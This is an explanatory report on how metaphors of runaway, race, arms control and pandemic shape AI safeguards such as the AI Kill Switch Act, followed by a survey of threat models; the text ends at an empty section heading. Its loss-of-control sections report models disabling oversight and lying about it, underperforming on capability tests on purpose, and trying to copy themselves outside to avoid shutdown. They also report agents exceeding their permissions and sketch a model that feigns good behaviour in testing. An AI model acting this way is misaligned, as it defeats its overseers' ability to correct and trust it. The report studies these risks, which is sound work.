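# How Metaphors of Runaway, Race, Arms Control and Pandemic Shape Proposed AI Safeguards

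## How a metaphor leads to a safeguard

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) usually compare it with an older danger, such as an explosion, an arms race, a weapon that needs a treaty or a virus that might escape from the laboratory. The safeguards they propose, meaning technical, legal or diplomatic measures to prevent or limit harm, often take their names from these comparisons, as with kill switches, brakes, inspectorates and containment. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) points out that even the field's name rests on a comparison with a human quality. These comparisons matter because a remedy that works on a car or a virus may fail on software.

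Four kinds of metaphor recur in the debate. In runaway metaphors, a machine or process gathers speed by itself, as a chain reaction does, so people propose a speed limit or a kill switch. In race metaphors, companies or countries compete for a prize that goes to whoever arrives first, so some people call for crash programmes, while those who dislike the contest call for a truce. In arms control metaphors, AI is a weapon that rival states could count, inspect and limit by treaty. In pandemic metaphors, AI spreads and copies itself, so early detection and containment come first.

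A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In mid-2026 the label covered systems such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. The *weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. *Compute* means the computing power that developers use to train or run models, and also the chips that supply it.

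### Source, target and mapping

The standard account of how metaphors work comes from linguistics. Couples say that their relationship has hit a dead end, gone off the track or reached a crossroads. Lakoff (1993), in *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor*, treated these phrases as products of one underlying pattern of thought. Travel is the *source*, the familiar thing people borrow from, and love is the *target*, the thing they are trying to understand. The *mapping* is the list of correspondences between the two: the lovers are travellers, the relationship is their vehicle, their shared goals are the destination, and their difficulties are obstacles on the road.

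The theory bears on policy because a metaphor can limit the options people see. When one of the lovers says, "We're stuck," the relationship is being treated as a stuck vehicle. Travellers in a stuck vehicle can get it moving again, stay in it and give up on arriving, or get out and leave it. Lakoff observes that the couple likewise see themselves as able to repair the relationship, remain in it without hope, or end it. They could also decide that they want different things from life than they once did, but the metaphor doesn't suggest this, because changing the destination wouldn't get a stuck vehicle moving.

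No metaphor fits every aspect of its subject. *Metaphors We Live By* (Lakoff and Johnson, 2003) gives the example of time as money. People spend, waste and budget time, but they cannot get an hour back, and there are no time banks. When people treat an argument as a war, they attack and defend positions and easily forget that their opponent is also giving up time in an effort at mutual understanding. An earlier article, *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (Lakoff and Johnson, 1980), makes the stronger claim that each metaphor "hides more than it highlights". People therefore need several metaphors for any abstract thing, and these will contradict one another. For example, ideas can be both plants and money, even though money is not a plant. If that is right, calling AI both a race and a contagion is not necessarily a mistake.

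In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) collects critics' objections that this theory's master list of metaphors leans towards Western, English-speaking cultures, relies on its compilers' intuition, and needs testing against large bodies of text and in experiments. These are serious problems for the claim that human thought is thoroughly metaphorical, but much less so for the modest claim that matters for AI policy, which is that describing a problem in terms of a familiar one suggests familiar responses.

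### Naming the problem

Donald Schön, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied a similar idea to government. *Generative metaphor* (Schön, 1993) examines how people "set the problems we later try to solve". Schön's main case was urban housing. Some planners saw a slum as a blight or disease, so they cleared the district, as one would cut out diseased tissue. Others could see the same slum as a natural community under threat, and so plan to protect it and help it along.

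*Generative metaphor and policy-making*, a summary from the encyclopedia of the Union of International Associations, says Schön recognised such a metaphor by the feeling that it is obvious what is wrong and what needs fixing. It also explains that the two groups of planners could not settle their dispute by collecting more facts because each had already selected its facts with a metaphor in mind. Schön held that officials already think in metaphors, mostly without noticing, and that they should spell the metaphor out and then look for the "disanalogies", the places where the familiar thing differs from the actual situation.

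This is a good reason to distinguish metaphors, analogies and frames. A *metaphor* describes one thing in terms of another, often with no argument for the comparison. "The AI race" is an example. An *analogy* is an explicit, feature-by-feature comparison made to draw lessons. For example, someone might list how AI chips do and do not resemble uranium to judge whether nuclear-style inspections would work, and a reader can object to any item on the list. A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that selects a problem, a cause and a remedy. It need not contain an image, as in "AI is a matter of consumer protection". Usage varies a good deal. Stone notes that some linguists use "frame" to mean the background knowledge that a word calls up, such as the seller and price implied by "buy".

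Combining Lakoff's account with Schön's gives a fairly short route from a word to a policy. A speaker picks a source that the audience knows. Some of its features carry over to the target and others are lost, and one of the source's own remedies then looks like common sense. When officials describe AI development as a race, for example, rivals and speed carry over, while cooperation is lost, as the European Parliament analysts complained. Officials then need a strong case for slowing down but none for speeding up.

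An advocate may also choose a safeguard first and then look for a metaphor to promote it. In that case, the metaphor explains little about where the safeguard came from. It is often hard to tell from a text alone which came first.

### Fifty-five comparisons

The fullest survey of metaphors for AI is *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI. It lists 55 of them in five groups, according to whether they describe what AI is (a black box, an alien), how it works (an agent, an autocomplete on steroids), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, a judge), or what side effects it has (a pollutant, a black swan). The list includes "frontier model", which engineers and legislators now use as if it were neutral, but which Maas reads as suggesting both danger and opportunity in a wild space with little organised oversight.

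Maas also identifies five stages at which comparisons affect a technology and the rules for it:

- **Invention and investment.** In the early 2000s the phrase "computer on wheels" reportedly helped to keep engineers and investors interested in electric cars after General Motors had cancelled its EV1.
- **Research into effects.** Treating software code as akin to legal text drew legal scholars into studying what code does to society.
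- **The political agenda.** Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines dwelt on the injuries, and it helped them; similar framing did less for the campaign against "killer robots".
- **Policymaking.** Officials who regard AI as a product turn to product safety law, which has little to offer on risks that arise while a model is still in development.
- **Legislation and the courts.** Artists suing the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools, which implies copying. Some on the other side preferred to picture an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which implies no copying at all.

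In a case with larger consequences, the American military for over a decade described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain for armed forces to defend, like land, sea, air and space. In Maas's account, this description expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The word's own influence is open to doubt, since generals had strategic and budgetary reasons to want that role whatever the internet was called. The same doubt applies to most of the review's cases. They show comparisons and policies occurring together, but it would take experiments to measure how much policy would have changed under another name.

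Maas's example of data is in some ways more useful, because it compares the same thing to four others, and each comparison implies a different property regime. If data is oil, it belongs to whoever extracts it. If it is sunlight, everyone should share it, and individual privacy matters less. If it is a public utility, it needs public investment and new institutions to look after it. If it is labour, the people whose activity produced it have rights. Maas asks policymakers to check which features a metaphor emphasises, which it leaves out, and what other metaphor they might have used. He declines to name a correct metaphor for AI or for anything else.

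The survey has little on safeguards. Nuclear weapons appear in it as the model for AI as a strategic asset, but pandemics have no entry of their own, and most entries describe what AI is, whereas the catastrophe metaphors describe events. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent studies with updates from 2026, reports no academic analysis of the metaphors used in talk of AI safety, such as "guardrails". It does quote Jack Stilgoe's quip about a headline in which the head of Anthropic warned that AI could be on a dangerous path without guardrails. Stilgoe wondered whether people should take a different path if this one is dangerous.

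### One bill, several images

One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the US Congress on 23 July 2026. Days earlier, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), OpenAI had confirmed that its models attacked the data pipelines of another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal testing. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the federal government order them to do so. The press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), includes endorsements from advocacy groups, whose leaders picture the bill in quite different ways.

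Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants no advanced model to go into use without "a reliable off switch". The metaphor comes from appliances, which sit in one place, are either on or off, and have a switch that a person can reach and use with almost no loss. It conveys certainty and gives voters a simple test, which is whether the system stops. But it leaves out everything between on and off. The bill covers slowing and suspending as well as stopping, yet Nextgov described a requirement that developers be able to power systems off immediately. The metaphor also leaves out copies. A company may run one model on many machines at once, and an outsider who has the weights can run it out of the company's reach. Another major difference is that appliances don't resist being switched off. In the press release that quotes Carson, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life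 Institute mentions controlled tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight and to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown.

Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, prefers a car metaphor. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says, meaning that drivers dare to speed only because they know they can stop. He argues that developers who can shut down their AI agents will release products sooner and win customers from rivals who cannot. Brakes work by degrees, so they describe the bill better than a switch does. The metaphor also presents a restraint as a selling point. But Beall is predicting how companies will behave, and his only support is a general remark that control systems helped earlier technologies gain the trust they needed to spread. His metaphor assumes that the driver will see the hazard and be able to stop in time. It also assumes that the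 driver does the braking, but the bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a role in braking too, which companies might find less appealing. The metaphor doesn't address whether AI development should be moving so fast.

Carson then uses a car metaphor himself, hoping that people will have "both hands firmly on the wheel" with a foot ready at the brake. Steering, unlike braking, involves constant attention and a choice of direction. The release lists three provisions of the bill: the ability to slow or stop a system, a graduated scheme for government intervention, and incident reports with preserved records. None of these provides a way to steer a system. The wheel also implies a single driver, but in practice the developer, its customers and the government would each control part of what a system does.

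So the same safeguard can be presented as an appliance part, a performance feature for cars or a habit of careful driving. This is politically useful because the bill's supporters have different aims. Moran says that AI is going to keep advancing and should. Beall wants American AI to accelerate. Connor Leahy of ControlAI supports the bill as a step towards dealing with the risk that superintelligent AI causes human extinction. The three would presumably disagree about many other bills. In his review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas uses a legal term, "incompletely theorized agreement", for cases where people back the same measure for different reasons. Loose wording makes such agreement easier, but it may cause problems later. If a system that hospitals or banks depend on misbehaves, an official will have to decide whether to slow it or cut it off, and officials who think of it as an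 appliance will lean towards a different choice from those who think of it as a car.

Conversely, one image can serve several safeguards. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) found that the notion of an "off switch" also recurs in a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that expects superintelligent AI to destroy humanity unless governments intervene. There it accompanies a call for countries to act together to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. Lieu and Moran's switch, by contrast, stops a particular system after something has gone wrong and leaves its developer free to build the next one.

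## Experiments on whether metaphors change policy views

Experimenters can test whether a metaphor changes policy views by giving similar groups of people the same facts in different words and comparing the policies they support. Most such experiments concern crime, war or climate change, and only a few concern AI. They suggest that changing a single word has at most a small effect on policy views. New information about a danger sometimes has a larger effect, though those results are also mixed.

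### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal beast or a literal virus. Participants wanted to hunt and cage the beast, and to trace the virus to its source and stop it spreading. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, but the statistics were the same in both versions. Enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, was proposed by 74% of those who read about a beast and 56% of those who read about a virus. The others wanted social reform, such as better schools or less poverty. The 18-point gap has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so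 the true effect could be modest or very large.

A second experiment, with 253 people online, used texts that differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus", and 71% and 54% of readers, respectively, favoured enforcement. In one variation, people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a text with neither word, and the two groups gave almost identical answers. In another, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose to look further into policing or prisons when the metaphor was in the first sentence, but there was no such gap when it was in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor organises the facts that come after it.

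Only 3% of the students identified the metaphor as an influence, and most pointed to the crime figures. The researchers took this as a sign that metaphors influence people without their noticing.

The study had two weaknesses. No group read about crime without a metaphor, so the results can't show whether the beast metaphor made people harsher or the virus metaphor made them milder. The one-word version also didn't limit the metaphor to one word, because the rest of the text said that the city's "defense systems" had weakened and that the city had "succumbed", which fits both an animal attack and an infection.

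Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tried to fix both flaws. They retested a later version of the experiment, from Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), in which readers chose from a list of five measures. They added a group that read that crime was a "problem", and a version of the text without the supporting imagery. They then counted how many of each person's top two choices were enforcement measures. In their largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, the average was 1.05 for people who read that crime was a beast, 1.09 for a virus and 1.10 for a problem. The beast group chose slightly fewer enforcement measures than the others, but the differences are well within chance.

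Three smaller experiments, one of them in Dutch, also found no effect of the metaphor, but each had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. In two of them, Steen and colleagues asked people for their preferences before and after reading. Reading about rising crime moved people towards enforcement whichever word the text used for crime, from 0.75 to 1.15 in the American experiment.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the scoring was out of date. The original studies had counted one of the five measures, developing neighbourhood watch programmes and doing more community outreach, as enforcement because people rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). By 2014 a new sample rated it 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, they found a metaphor effect in Steen's largest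 experiment and in a new one of their own with 526 people. They found the effect again in another experiment, with 521 people, which avoided the disputed measure by offering only police patrols or school reform.

This reply is only partly convincing. Rescoring an answer after a failed replication gives researchers room to find the result they hoped for, and the older rating came from just 35 people. The two-option experiment avoids that objection and is the best evidence for the authors' position. But neither new experiment included a plain-language group. The authors argue that no wording is truly neutral, since "problem" is also less vivid than "beast". That is fair, but without such a group their experiments can show only that two metaphors differ in effect, not that a metaphor has more effect than an ordinary description.

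The effects in dispute are small by statistical standards. The 2013 experiments found effects of 0.15 and 0.17 on Cohen's *w*, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. In two evenly divided groups, that would still be a gap of about 15 percentage points, a politically useful shift from changing one word.

### War, race and longer texts

Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Thibodeau tested the war and race metaphors, which are also common in talk about AI. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) against Climate Change* (2017), people read a short news article that described the effort against climate change as a war, as a race or in neutral terms. Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version, and said they were more willing to change their own behaviour. Their answers just after reading are weak evidence of what they would later do. The result is also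 hard to apply to AI, because the race in the article was against a shared problem, whereas the AI race is usually against China.

Metaphors in real debates come inside longer arguments. Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022), in *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, wrote a newspaper opinion piece that urged the United Nations to intervene between two invented countries. Different versions said the region risked being "trapped" in war (a familiar metaphor), "entangled" in it (a fresher one) or "involved" in it (no metaphor). Among 331 readers, average agreement with sending troops differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale, at 5.65, 5.36 and 5.27 respectively. The fresher metaphors had an indirect positive effect on support, by making the piece seem better argued and better written. In two further experiments with a shorter piece, with 301 and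 608 readers, that effect disappeared, and the fresher metaphors worked through how much readers enjoyed the text. Because the mechanism changed with the length of the piece, an advocate could hardly rely on it.

Ahrens and colleagues also summarize three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. On average, metaphors persuade slightly better than literal wording, but the results vary a lot, and in some experiments metaphors had no effect or made a text less persuasive. Researchers have linked describing illness as a war both to kinder views of patients and to fatalism about the disease. Warnings that compare AI with a catastrophe might likewise leave some people alarmed and others resigned, though none of these experiments tested that.

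### The arms race experiment

The experiment closest to this report's subject is part of a survey of 2,000 Americans by Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. One group read nothing more, and each of the others read one of three messages:

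- **Stay ahead.** The United States should invest heavily to keep its lead. A leaked memo compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb.
- **Risk of war.** A race could lead both countries to deploy military AI that they don't understand or can't control. Elon Musk called competition over AI the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity.** This gave the same warning about military AI, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and could also be made to serve the good of the world.

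People then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that might worsen the race. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The table gives weighted shares from *Appendix B* to the survey and correlations from *Appendix C*.

| Message | Agree with investing | Disagree with investing | Agree with cooperating | Correlation between answers |
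|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | −0.06 |
| Stay ahead | 48% | 17% | 46% | −0.03 |
| Risk of war | 46% | 20% | 50% | −0.12 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | −0.01 |

Only the risk-of-war message clearly moved opinion. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the share of people who agreed fell by about three percentage points. The 27% matches the fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to about 0.45 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), if "don't know" answers count as the overall average, as *Appendix A* specifies. The percentage depends on where the scale puts its zero. If the same answers were numbered from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or by less than 5%. Support weakened slightly, with fewer people strongly in favour (18% instead of 23%) and more opposed.

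It isn't clear what caused even this effect. The risk-of-war and common-humanity messages open with the same paragraph about accidents and escalation, so that paragraph can't be the whole explanation. The cause may have been Musk's mention of a world war, Musk's name, or the lack of Hawking's hopeful ending. The result may also be due to chance, since the design allowed six comparisons (three messages and two statements) and only one stood out. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which guards against picking a method to suit the data but not against a chance result.

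A bigger limitation of the experiment as a test of metaphor is that it cannot isolate the effect of the phrase "AI arms race", because every group read it, including the group given no further message. The experiment does show that a call to stay ahead that included a comparison to the Manhattan Project did not raise support for military spending among people who had already read about a race.

Another part of the survey came closer to changing only the wording. Zhang and Dafoe asked some people whether AI needs careful management, some whether robots do, and some whether both do. The answers didn't differ significantly. More than 80% of each group agreed, which left little room for the wording to make a difference.

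The correlation between the two statements across all groups was −0.05, which is in some ways the most useful finding. It means that knowing someone's answer on one barely helps predict their answer on the other. If people saw investment and cooperation as alternatives, those who favoured one would tend to oppose the other, and the correlation would be strongly negative. The weak correlation makes sense, because a government can pay for military AI while it negotiates common safety standards, and some people believe that a strong country gets better terms. Each statement mentioned a downside, but neither said that investing would make cooperation harder. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that future messages should explain this.

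Another reason is that many people had no firm view. In the group with no further message, more than a third either took the middle position on investment or said they didn't know, and such answers pull a correlation towards zero. Zhang and Dafoe also report that 29% of those who favoured cooperation favoured investment too. That figure is oddly low. Since the two answers were almost unrelated, it should be close to the share of the whole sample that favoured investment, which was almost half.

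### Messages about the dangers of AI

Other tests of AI messages change the argument along with the imagery. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports that, in an experiment within a nationally representative American survey, people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of friendly assistants or menacing film robots had no effect by themselves, but they altered the effect of the text. Pandora's box is a catastrophe metaphor because it depicts a release that no one can undo. But "social progress" also makes a different claim about what AI will bring, so either the claim or the image could explain the difference in support.

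The largest programme of tests had a similar problem. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research with 8,255 people in the United States. In interviews, researchers tested metaphors for how AI worsens social bias, including an amplifier, steroids, a telescope and a rigged game. A survey experiment with 1,557 people then included messages in which AI amplifies bias and others in which it tears data into shreds and tapes them back together. Much of the explanation around those two images is the same, so comparing them would be a fairly good test of metaphor. FrameWorks instead compared each message with a group that read nothing, so any difference might come from learning about biased data. The messages were about bias, and none pictured a runaway machine, a treaty or an outbreak.

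Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by those about children, and messages about existential risk, including human extinction, did worst. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came only fourth. The paper's explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and care most about what affects their own lives. This is plausible, but the study didn't test any of these reasons.

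The test also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. A ranking shows only which messages people prefer, and even the lowest-ranked message might persuade more people than no message at all. With only three messages per theme, a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The result can help a campaigner who has room for one message choose which harm to mention, but it has little to do with metaphor.

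More recent focus groups suggest that people's response to catastrophic risk depends on whether they have heard of a real case. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions with conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. In the first round, the script on catastrophic risk relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the script instead described the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and Engagious reports that the new script had a sizable persuasive effect.

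This was not a controlled experiment, because the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds. It also gives no sample sizes or scores. Still, the finding fits with that of Steen and colleagues, in which a report of rising crime moved readers whatever the report called crime. The second script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Here the facts seem to have made the familiar images believable, rather than the reverse. Participants in the first round backed all six proposed safeguards, including a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

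### What the public already wants

People already have fairly strong opinions about AI leadership before they encounter a metaphor. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 2,000 people rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. About 72% gave it at least a 6, and 37% gave it a 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important. The two surveys offered different answer options, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a decline.

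RAND's conclusion that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a competitive race goes further than the survey answers support. The question was about leading, and people can want their country to lead without wanting it to hurry or drop safety rules. RAND's own analysis also gives some reason for doubt, because people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND suggests that many of them were thinking of the technology's opportunities.

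For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in December 2025. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, who enforced the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first more often than those that put innovation first, by 12 percentage points. This preference was among the strongest in the United States and was not statistically significant in China. Overall, people also preferred international rules to national ones, but by a much smaller margin, and this preference did not appear in the United States or China.

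The experiment varied the content of the policies and used no metaphors, so it gives an idea of the existing views a metaphor would have to overcome. Americans apparently want both to be ahead and to put safety first, much as Zhang and Dafoe's respondents were willing both to invest and to cooperate. Politicians can therefore find a poll in their favour whether they talk of a race or of brakes.

### Whether officials reason from analogies

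All these studies tested students or members of the public. Officials know more about the issues and have party positions and budgets to defend. Lundgren and Tallberg found that even within the public, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others. So an effect found in an online panel may not carry over to officials.

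*Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, is the best-known argument that officials do reason from analogies. It examines the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of troops to the South. Khong argued that an analogy helps decision-makers define the situation, judge the stakes and find a remedy, and then assess each option's chances of success, morality and dangers. Most of President Johnson's advisers thought of Korea, where the United States had stopped an invasion from the north, or of Munich, where Britain and France had given in to Hitler. George Ball, who opposed escalation, thought of Dien Bien Phu, where the French had lost their own war in Vietnam.

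Khong's best evidence concerns Johnson's choice between particular options. A general hostility to communism could explain why Johnson intervened, but not why he rejected the heavier attacks that some of his military advisers wanted. Khong again pointed to Korea, where China had entered the war when American forces advanced towards its border. An analogy picked afterwards for a speech would be unlikely to affect such a detailed decision, or to appear in private papers written before it.

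There are good objections to Khong's account. A planner who had never thought about Korea could have worried about China, which had a huge army and a border with North Vietnam. Ball may have found Dien Bien Phu persuasive because he already opposed the war. In *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (1995), Andrew Taylor and John Rourke studied the debate in Congress before the 1991 Gulf War and concluded that members mostly used analogies to justify positions that their party and ideology already explained. Both accounts can be right, because Khong studied a small group deliberating in private over an open decision, while many members of Congress were explaining in public a vote they had already settled on.

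Most of the visible talk about AI safeguards is closer to the debate in Congress. Brad Carson, for example, used the metaphor of an off switch and Mark Beall that of brakes to promote the AI Kill Switch Act, which already existed. Engagious also started with six safeguards and rewrote the story around them until it worked. In cases like these the metaphor didn't produce the proposal, although it may help the proposal pass.

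A metaphor can also show which side a speaker is on. In their 2015 reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky told 242 people that one city official called crime a beast and another called it a virus, and asked which policy each official supported. People tended to match the official who said "beast" with patrols and prison, and the one who said "virus" with jobs, schools and neighbourhood watch. A senator who talks about "the AI race" may therefore be telling allies her position, and the metaphor may not have changed anyone's mind or shaped her own view. To show that it shaped her policy, a historian would need the kind of evidence Khong looked for, such as a memo written before the decision in which an official rejects a workable option because of the comparison.

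## The threat models researchers hold

A *threat model* states how harm would come about: who or what causes it, by which steps, how fast, and where someone could stop it. Researchers can use threat models to test the safeguards that metaphors suggest. A safeguard *fits* a threat if it would interrupt a step that the harm depends on.

Six questions do most to decide which safeguards would work:

- What starts the harm? Measures against criminals do little about a fault in training.
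- How fast does it move? An inspector who visits twice a year won't catch something that takes a weekend.
- Where does the system run? A developer can shut down its own servers but not somebody else's.
- Is there an adversary, meaning someone or something that adapts to get round the safeguard?
- Is the harm visible while there is still time to act?
- Can people reverse it?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on most of these threats with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks from wide adoption. It covers research published before December 2025, and some of its statements about what AI cannot do are now out of date. In 2022, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind published a classification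 focused on misaligned AI, which sorted accounts of catastrophe by what went wrong in training and how that led to disaster.

### Misuse for cyber and biological attack

*Misuse* is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. In a cyberattack, for example, a person picks a target, and the AI system helps find a weakness, write the code and carry out the intrusion. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. They also cite a November 2025 report by an AI developer that an attacker had used its models for 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people making only the main decisions.

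If an attacker uses a model on an AI company's servers, the company can spot the activity and close the account. An attacker can also download an *open-weight* model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it where no company can watch. Either way, the attacker is a person who will rephrase a refused request or break it into innocent-looking pieces. Victims can usually rebuild their systems and change their passwords, but they can't retrieve leaked data.

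Researchers mostly agree that AI is already helping cyberattackers. They disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more, since finding a flaw helps both those who want to exploit it and those who want to repair it. Bengio and colleagues leave the question open, but they point out that defenders in critical sectors are at a disadvantage because, unlike attackers, they need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it. It is also unclear how much of the recent rise in attacks is due to AI, because better detection would increase the number recorded.

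A biological attack has more steps. Someone must learn how to make a pathogen or toxin, obtain the materials, succeed in the laboratory and release the product. AI helps most with the learning and with fixing laboratory mistakes. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Some experts reply that novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to do the difficult practical work. Giving novices an AI system and seeing whether they can make a weapon might settle the matter, but it could break national laws or treaties, so researchers often test harmless procedures instead. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice.

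Preparation is slow, so there are chances to intervene, for example when someone tries to buy materials. After a release, a contagious pathogen could spread quickly, and nobody can reverse the deaths. Where the AI runs also matters less than in a cyberattack, because shutting down the model doesn't stop a person who already has its advice.

### Loss of control

*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot readily stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. In their account, this requires that a system be able to undermine human control, that it tend to use that ability, and that someone deploy it where it has the access to do damage.

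The tendency could come from *misalignment*, which means that a system behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Sometimes the training goal is a poor stand-in for the real one. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but no better at being right. Sometimes a model learns the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. (An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, often over many steps and with little supervision.)

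In the sudden version of the threat, a highly capable misaligned model behaves well during testing, so its developer gives it wide access. It then disables the monitoring, obtains computing power elsewhere or copies itself, and resists attempts to shut it down. The final stage could take hours or weeks, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, might shorten the whole sequence. This threat differs from the others because the AI system is itself the adversary, so a test that would catch a merely unreliable model might not catch one that recognises the test.

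Laboratory evidence supports parts of this. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", the models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Other models scored worse than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. But the "at all costs" instruction invites the behaviour the researchers were looking for, and the models usually made basic mistakes or got caught. Some experts think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Others consider human extinction plausible. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to different expectations about AI's future abilities, its tendencies and how people will deploy it.

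In February 2026 they judged that existing systems could not cause loss of control, partly because agents lost track of what they were doing on long tasks. They added that the length of the tasks agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Judgements about what agents can't do therefore need frequent revision.

People could also lose control through many small failures, without any system attempting a takeover. Companies give agents more and more work, and some of the agents cut corners or exceed their permissions. Staff notice and fix only some of these problems. Eventually so much depends on the agents that stopping them would be very disruptive, and nobody knows which ones to trust. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had documented dozens of cases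 of agents plainly violating their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies. These cases show that small failures are common, but not that they add up, since companies may learn from each one. The accumulation would be more worrying if agents failed in the same way at the same time or worked together. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, there was little evidence of either.

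### Competition between developers or states

In this threat model, a developer that fears falling behind shortens its tests or gives its agents access it would otherwise withhold. Its rivals see the release and do the same. States may act similarly with military systems. Bengio and colleagues mention economic incentives, strategic pressure and the belief that early adopters will keep their advantage. They expect the pressure to be worst where safeguards are expensive or slow to develop.

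Competition mostly adds to other threats by making accidents and misuse more likely. War is the main exception, since rivalry could lead to it directly. Competitive pressure builds over months or years, whereas a military crisis could escalate in hours. Rivals adapt to each other's moves, as attackers do, but they may also prefer a truce that everyone keeps, so governments have something to negotiate. Outsiders can see product launches and spending but not the tests a company skipped. The company can run those tests later, but nobody can recall open weights or undo a war.

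The pressure depends on how much caution slows a developer down. A two-week delay for testing would rarely decide who leads a market, but a two-year delay might. This threat model is therefore more convincing for safeguards that nobody knows how to build yet than for ordinary checks before release.

### Gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk

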